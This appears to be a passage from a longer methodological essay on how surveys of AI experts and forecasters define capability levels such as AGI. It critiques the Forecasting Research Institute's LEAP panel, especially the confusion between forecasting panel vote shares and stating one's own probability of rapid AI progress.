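In LEAP's spring 2026 wave, the same experts gave widely separated dates for two capability levels. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a benchmark run by METR, which measures AI agents by how long their tasks take human experts. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050.

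The median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying by 80% lowers the chances to 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is only approximate, because the medians may come from different people, but 2050, the year most people will quote, is probably several years too early as an unconditional forecast.

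The institute's post on the results also defines AGI in two ways:

| | Main text | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | "Top human performance" |
| Range of work | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | "Vast majority" of non-physical work tasks |
| Cost | At most five times human labour | Not mentioned |
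| Event to date | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | First commercial system to do it |

A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that beats 95% of lawyers but not the best ones could pass the main text's test and fail the footnote's. One that beats the best lawyers but costs fifty times their salary would pass the footnote's test and fail the main text's. Panellists probably answered the main text's version, since it appears in the description of the question, but the survey form would show which wording they saw.

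The main text's definition of AGI covers much less work than HLMI does, yet LEAP's median date for AGI was three years later than the 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI. The surveys differ in their respondents, their methods and the standard of human performance they set, but here too the stricter definition doesn't have the later date.

### Tying the question to a benchmark

Asking about a benchmark should remove most of the doubt about which capability level respondents have in mind, because METR's measurements determine whether a model has reached eight hours. In the same wave, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The two groups might still interpret "eight-hour task" differently, but most of the nine-year gap is presumably a disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

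The experts' own answers are harder to reconcile. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best score at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the score would pass eight hours around September 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Many of them may have expected progress to slow down, or they may have thought carefully about the end of 2026 and given 2030 as a round number, and an interviewer could ask which.

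On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast for all of 2026 had nearly come true with more than seven months to go, and anyone using the 2030 date now has to allow for the progress since then. Underestimates like this are not unusual. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

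Errors like these are easier to learn from when the capability level is fixed, because the forecaster can't say afterwards that they meant something else. But few people care about the benchmark for its own sake. A model could pass METR's software tasks and still be unable to run a small office, and experts disagree about how well success at one predicts success at the other.

### Several definitions in one tournament

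The most extensive evidence from people who dated several levels comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares their answers for four milestones. The first two come from the tournament and the others from a survey of the participants just afterwards:

| Milestone | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
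|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI": one system passes four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI: world output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

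A straight line between the superforecasters' two answers about Bostrom gives a probability of roughly 42% for 2070, more than three times their probability for AGI as the later survey defined it. The same line reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. Hadshar uses the dates to rank the definitions and infers that superforecasters considered advanced AI the least demanding. This is similar to inferring David's level from the headline date.

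Not all of these differences can be attributed to the definitions. Forecasters in the tournament worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate, unlike those in the survey. Only about 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, compared with 78 in the survey. ChatGPT also came out while the survey was open, but if anything this should have made the later answers more optimistic, so it can't explain why they were lower.

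One comparison within the survey avoids these problems. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed with the bare statement "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", that is, by 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these gaps. People may have had an easier kind of AGI in mind when they read the short statement, or they may find it easier to tick "agree" than to write down 50%. Asking them to judge Systems A, B and C would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

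### What AI can already do

If a respondent says that AI reached the milestone last year, the capability level they have in mind can't be higher than that of last year's best system. The answer to a one-line question, "Does any existing AI already meet this definition?", puts a limit on that level.

Respondents differ in how much they know about current AI. A researcher who says current AI falls short may have a high bar or may not have tried a recent model. The survey should therefore name one system, describe a few things it has done, and ask whether that meets the respondent's bar. This is another vignette, with the advantage that the system is real, though respondents may already have strong feelings about the company behind it.

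Listing criteria is a more thorough version. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, gave researchers ten possible criteria of intelligence with short definitions. Respondents ticked those that mattered for their own use of the word, and those that current systems based on large language models lacked. The 303 people who completed the survey, between November 2024 and January 2025, mostly agreed about what mattered:

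| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

This agreement doesn't show that respondents had the same level in mind. At least 24% considered reasoning relevant and didn't tick it as lacking, while many others considered it relevant and did tick it as lacking. Both groups were judging the same kind of system, so they probably disagreed about how much reasoning is enough, or about what reasoning is. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may have meant different things to different respondents. The answers on embodiment support this, since 47% didn't tick it as lacking even though most of these systems have no body.

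The checklist was also harder to fill in than it sounds. Many people dropped out when the questions moved from their background to intelligence, and Højer and colleagues suggest that even interested researchers struggle to say what they mean by "intelligence". A checklist is most useful for finding out which abilities should vary between the vignettes. If almost nobody thinks a body matters, for example, the researcher can write all the vignettes about software rather than robots.

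### The last job to go

Before its FAOL question, ESPAI asks people to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Their answer reveals the hardest case they have thought of. Someone who names nurses has a different obstacle in mind from someone who names mathematicians. Naming a job may itself affect the headline date, so here the question has to come after respondents have given that date.

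The researcher can also infer the capability level from the dates a respondent gives, without relying on the job they name. Someone who dates HLMI before the full automation of AI researchers presumably has in mind a machine that can't do all of an AI researcher's work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports figures from the 2023 ESPAI that suggest this reading, with a 25% chance of HLMI by the early 2030s but a median of 5% for the job of AI researcher by 2033. But the 25% matches the combined curve, and the median answer for HLMI within ten years was 10%, so the gap between medians is much smaller. Grace and colleagues also put the two questions to different people, so the figures can't show what any one respondent had in mind.

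### What a company would do

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines one of its milestones by a business decision. Its Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. This definition doesn't need separate thresholds for reliability, cost and human help, because a company would consider all three when deciding. For example, an AI that ruins one project in a hundred might still be worth keeping, so nobody has to decide in advance whether 99% reliability is enough.

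The company will never face this choice, though, so respondents have to imagine it. Some may consider what the engineers know about the company's products, and others may consider only how fast they write code. The definition also covers only coding. It would work well as one of several vignettes, with similar ones for other occupations. For instance, the survey could ask when a large hospital would rather lose its human radiologists than its AI.

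The AI Futures Project's forecasters say it is unclear what length of task on METR's benchmark corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Two people who agree about future benchmark scores could therefore still give dates for the Automated Coder that are years apart. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

### Supposing that AI has passed a test

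A conditional question asks people to suppose that AI has reached a certain capability level and say what would follow. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was by 2029. The median was 20% for experts and 8% for superforecasters. When they were asked to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

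This suggests that the superforecasters' doubts were mainly about whether AI would become that capable, not about what would happen if it did. With so few people, one or two different answers could have changed the result. The choice of test also mattered. Both groups learned little from supposing that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

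METR carefully defined acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, but still saw signs that participants had read the concepts differently. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while superforecasters were split. The two groups' forecasts of extreme effects on society remained far apart even when both assumed that the acceleration had happened. They may have disagreed partly about what AGI would do and partly about whether the accelerated world included AGI. Asking which of Systems A, B and C would exist in that world would have shown how much of the gap came from the second disagreement.

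### Long forms, leading descriptions and outdated levels

Reading three descriptions, judging them and dating each one might add two or three minutes to a survey, which is a lot given that the 2023 ESPAI took about 16 minutes in total. To save time, *Anchoring Vignettes* suggests showing each vignette to only a quarter of the respondents. That works if other answers in the survey predict which capability level a respondent has in mind. Nobody knows which answers would predict this for AI researchers, and separating level from pace requires all the dates from the same person. It is better to show all three systems to a random third of respondents and none to the rest.

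Hu and colleagues found that well-designed pictures took much less time than text and made the levels easier to tell apart. A short video of an AI system at work may be a poor equivalent because it shows only one task. Someone who watches a robot fold a shirt could easily forget that the system is supposed to do every manual job.

The descriptions can also change people's answers, so the headline question comes first and people judge the systems in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* warns that respondents who see vignettes in order may spread their answers evenly across the scale. With three AI systems, people who are unsure may accept the middle one. To check for this, the researcher can give half the group Systems A, B and C and the other half B, C and a stronger System D that outperforms the best human teams at everything. If the second half is less willing to accept System B, the choice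 of systems is affecting where people set the threshold.

Descriptions of AI capabilities can go out of date as AI improves, a problem health researchers don't have when they describe a headache. The 2022 tournament's "advanced AI" had to answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learn the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Current models are far beyond the programming level, so the date when AI meets the definition now depends on the other criteria, and may depend on whether anyone trains a leading model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

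A survey that runs for years therefore needs spare levels at the top. When System A arrives, the researcher should keep it in the survey for at least one more round and ask whether it already exists. Respondents who say no either read the description more strictly or haven't heard the news, and the researcher can find out which by asking a follow-up question that names the system. By then, respondents may also have raised their bar for HLMI as they got used to what machines can do. The researcher can distinguish a higher bar from a change in how fast respondents expect AI to improve only if both rounds use the same descriptions.

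## Asking what a future expert panel will conclude

A careful description can ensure that forecasters have the same level of AI in mind, but someone still has to decide whether AI has reached it. In 2030, AI might write publishable novels and still need help loading a dishwasher. Experts will disagree about whether that counts as rapid progress, and no official statistic will settle the matter.

Surveyors can avoid this problem with intersubjective resolution, which means scoring a forecast against a later panel's judgment of what happened rather than a measured fact. Even if experts disagree about whether progress was rapid, anyone can count the panel's votes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can then pay prizes for accuracy, which gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, and can learn over time whose forecasts to trust.

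FRI uses "intersubjective" more narrowly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* lists its question about AI progress under "ground truth", presumably because a poll's result is a fact. It keeps "intersubjective" for methods that reward people by comparing their answers with other participants' answers, and FRI plans to use one in 2030 to encourage panelists to vote honestly. But Connacher Murphy, a co-author, later defended the question as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, using the term in the broader sense used here.

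### LEAP's three scenarios

In LEAP's first round, in summer 2025, FRI described three possible states of AI. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for the general level of AI progress by then.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
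| Freelance coding | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Need normal editing | Could win a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any US home as well as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if it costs no more than a professional's salary and is about as reliable as a professional.

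In December 2030, FRI will ask the panel which scenario best matches progress to date. If the panel no longer exists or its make-up has changed a lot, FRI will recruit another with the original mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

The experts' average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate. For rapid progress, superforecasters averaged 14% and the public 26%.

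### Belief, verdict and share

FRI first reported the 23% as the chance of a rapid-progress world. Yarrow Bouchard, who had already criticised the scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed that FRI hadn't asked for a chance at all. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum known as titotal then worked out the consequences, and showed that three different questions had become mixed up:

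| Question | Wording |
|---|---|
| Belief | What is the chance that progress will be rapid? |
| Verdict | What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? |
| Share | What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? |

FRI asked about the share, but a footnote in its report described the question as asking about the verdict, and the main text presented the answers as beliefs.

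The belief and the verdict differ because the panel can be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, but also think there is a 20% chance that the panel will say "rapid" if it doesn't. Their answer to the verdict question should be

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

Of those 36 percentage points, 15 come from worlds in which the panel wrongly calls progress rapid. This can happen even if the forecaster doesn't think the panel is biased. If the panel has a 10% chance of error in either kind of world, the answer is still 28%, because the forecaster considers worlds without rapid progress much more likely, so the panel is more likely to wrongly call progress rapid than to miss rapid progress.

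With the original error rates, the probability a forecaster gives for the panel's verdict is higher than their own belief if that belief is below two thirds, and lower if it is above. According to titotal, the two answers match only if the forecaster is certain that the panel will get it right. They can also match if the two kinds of error cancel out. For a forecaster with a 23% belief and a panel that recognises rapid progress 90% of the time, this would happen if the panel mistakenly called progress rapid in only 3% of the cases where it wasn't.

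### The best answer about a share

A share is harder to forecast than a verdict, because the best answer depends on how the surveyor scores it. In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members. The forecaster again gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 11 if it doesn't. (The post says 13 instead of 11, but its results fit 11.)

If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by their chances:

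0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 panelists, or 35%.

If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the best answer is 11 panelists, or 19%. Raising the answer from 11 to 12 brings it one step closer to the truth with a 23% chance and takes it one step further away with a 77% chance, so it isn't worth it. The average penalties show how the two rules reward different answers:

| Answer | Average squared error | Average size of error |
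|---|---|---|
| 11 panelists (19%) | 332 | 8.7 |
| 13 panelists (23%) | 301 | 9.8 |
| 20 panelists (35%) | 256 | 13.6 |

The forecaster's actual belief, 23%, isn't the best answer under either rule. LEAP scores this kind of question by squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is 35%, even though they expect the share to be either 86% or 19% and would be surprised by anything in between.

Readers of the survey have to work backwards from the share to the belief. If every expert expected the panel to vote as in this example, an average answer of 23%, or about 13 of 57 panelists, would imply an average belief of

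(13.1 − 11) / (49 − 11) ≈ 6%.

If the experts instead ignored the panel and wrote down their own beliefs, the average belief was 23%. The published number fits both cases, although the experts' opinions about AI would be very different in each.

Under one condition, the share does equal the belief. Bouchard imagines someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable technological singularity before the end of 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. Everyone on the panel would then agree, so the share would be either 100% or 0%. With squared error, the best answer is 51%, exactly the person's belief. (If only the size of the error counted, it would be 100%.)

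This is probably the best case for treating LEAP's shares as probabilities, but it requires a panel that is certain to be unanimous and correct. A panel judging LEAP's scenarios is unlikely to meet that condition, because progress can be uneven. In a rationale that FRI published, one respondent predicted rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. Panelists looking back on such a world could reasonably disagree about which scenario fits best.

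The same problem affects comparisons between groups. FRI's report describes the public's 26% as one of the few cases in which the public expected faster progress than experts. Suppose both groups actually gave rapid progress a 15% chance and thought that 85% of panelists would recognise it. If experts expected 12% of panelists to choose "rapid" even when progress was not rapid, and the public expected 16%, their best answers would be 23% and 26%. The whole difference could therefore come from the public having a slightly lower opinion of the panel.

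### Signs that people misread the question

FRI's full question is three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and doesn't remind respondents at the end that they are forecasting other people's votes. After asking what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario, FRI also tells respondents to select the one that "best represents your views". Someone who follows that instruction will report their own belief instead of forecasting the panel's votes.

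At least one forecaster, David Mathers, confused the questions. He had cited the result in an argument with Bouchard as a reason to take rapid progress more seriously. He later wrote that he had thought it was about the chance that a plurality of the panel would choose a scenario, which is the verdict question. He called his mistake decent evidence that the question was "too confusing to be useful", and largely withdrew his argument.

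titotal treats this as an admission that Mathers answered the wrong question. That is the natural reading, but he wrote the comment months after the survey, so he may have understood the question when he answered it and misremembered it later. Even then, his mistake shows how easily a reader can turn a share into a probability.

The survey's own report contains similar mistakes. Besides the share, verdict and belief versions, its summary has a fourth, in which respondents forecast what "the average LEAP panelist" will say. People who had spent months on the survey described one question in four ways, so busy respondents probably did not all understand it correctly.

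The rationales are weaker evidence. In two of those that FRI published in support of rapid progress, the forecasters give their own odds or date for AGI and, at least in the quoted text, don't mention how the panel will vote. But a forecaster needs a view about AI before estimating a share of the vote, and may simply not have written down the second step. LEAP's respondents have also misread a simpler question, about AI in classrooms, so badly that FRI dropped it from the analysis.

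Some people therefore probably answered the belief or verdict question, but nobody knows how many. FRI could find out by asking a random sample of respondents what they thought the percentages meant, although many will have forgotten by now.

### Whether the slow scenario is too advanced

Bouchard originally complained that such an advanced slow scenario could anchor people's answers too high, and would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031. Bouchard puts the chance that AI reaches the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%.

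In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard supports this with forecasts about household robots. The Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst whom Bouchard considers very optimistic about robots, expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores in about 2035. Both dates fall after 2030, but the forecasts concern much better machines than the one in the slow scenario, which only has to load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. A more comparable forecast came from an expert panel in 2020 and 2021, which estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years. That suggests the robot was a debatable prediction rather than a far-fetched one.

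Murphy replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario. If AI stagnates, "slow" is still the closest of the three, so respondents who expect stagnation can choose it. This reply addresses the objection that the list is incomplete, but not the objection that it anchors respondents. In Schwarz's example of television viewing, every respondent could also find an option that fitted, but the range of options still changed their answers.

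The "best matching" rule also makes the 28% for slow progress hard to interpret, because the figure combines expectations of complete stagnation with expectations of robots that do the dishes. Yet the original summary described slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", which is almost the opposite of Bouchard's reading. Murphy also reported that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario in 2025. If respondents disagree this much about what the scenario means, the panelists who vote in 2030 may too.

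Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, argued that other questions in the survey let people express low expectations. If there were a strong anchoring effect, he reasoned, it should either have distorted those answers too, which he found implausible, or have made them visibly inconsistent with the scenario answers. This would be a useful check if the questions were similar enough, but Bouchard found them hard to compare. Tereick agreed that, in hindsight, FRI could have worded the scenario question better and perhaps offered a fourth option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios.

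### The authors' replies and the correction

The main reason for asking about the panel was to have a question that could be scored. Ezra Karger, another co-author, added that the panel's view can be more useful than an individual's. He imagines a stubborn panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. We learn little from Bob's own opinion, but he may still be good at predicting what his colleagues will say, and FRI can reward him for accurate predictions.

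titotal accepts that this is a reasonable aim, but replies that one answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. A forecaster might say 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it. Another might say 50% because they think the panelists will vote at random.

Karger also objected to calling the error important. The report has five main findings, each based on several pieces of evidence, and he didn't think the error greatly affected any of them. titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report. But only a handful of the report's 18 questions are about AI progress in general, and FRI cited this question twice in the post announcing the results. People often quote a single number from a long report, as Mathers did, and the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 is an obvious one to choose.

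By early December 2025, FRI had corrected the report and the announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but if some respondents thought they were giving their own probability of rapid progress, it misdescribes their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still uses panels and scenarios. Its 2026 AGI forecast asked a verdict question: what is the chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists? This avoids the problem with shares, but the answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. In the same round, FRI asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario, and in another 2026 round it asked people to forecast risks under specific AI progress scenarios. How people understand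 the scenarios therefore matters for interpreting the risk forecasts as well as the timelines.

### Asking for the belief as well

titotal proposes replacing the share question with three others:

- What chance do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- What is the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?
- If progress is rapid in your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? (The same for slow and moderate.)

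Readers learn what respondents believe from the first question, and FRI can score answers to the second. Asking both together also makes misreading less likely, because respondents can see that one is about their own view and the other is about the panel's verdict. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and a panel verdict of "rapid" a 36% chance has clearly separated the two. Identical answers would be harder to interpret, since the respondent may trust the panel completely or may not have noticed the difference between the questions.

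The third question is harder to score than titotal suggests. The score depends on what the forecaster will think of AI progress in 2030, so FRI would have to ask them again then, and they could choose the scenario that made their old forecast look best. Forecasters would also estimate only how many panelists will agree with them, not what the others will choose, so an analyst couldn't use their answers to calculate the total share expected to pick "rapid". If the survey has room for only two questions, the first two are better.

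FRI can't check a respondent's own belief against an outcome, so respondents have no financial reason to report it carefully. They may also be less candid about their own views than about other people's. A commenter on titotal's post points out that researchers often ask what others think for this reason. But FRI already asks for beliefs that it can't score. In the same 2025 round, it asked for the chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of various past technologies, told respondents that it would never resolve the question, and offered prizes for good rationales instead of accuracy.

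The survey would also take longer, because respondents would have to enter six percentages instead of three, and it already took the median expert 44 minutes. Murphy says that FRI tested versions of the question with a section on current AI capabilities, and that additions like this burden respondents and can make their answers worse. But respondents spend most of their effort reading the scenarios, which they would still do only once, so the second set of percentages might add a minute or two. To keep its results comparable with those from 2025, FRI could give a random half of the panel the old share question for one more round.
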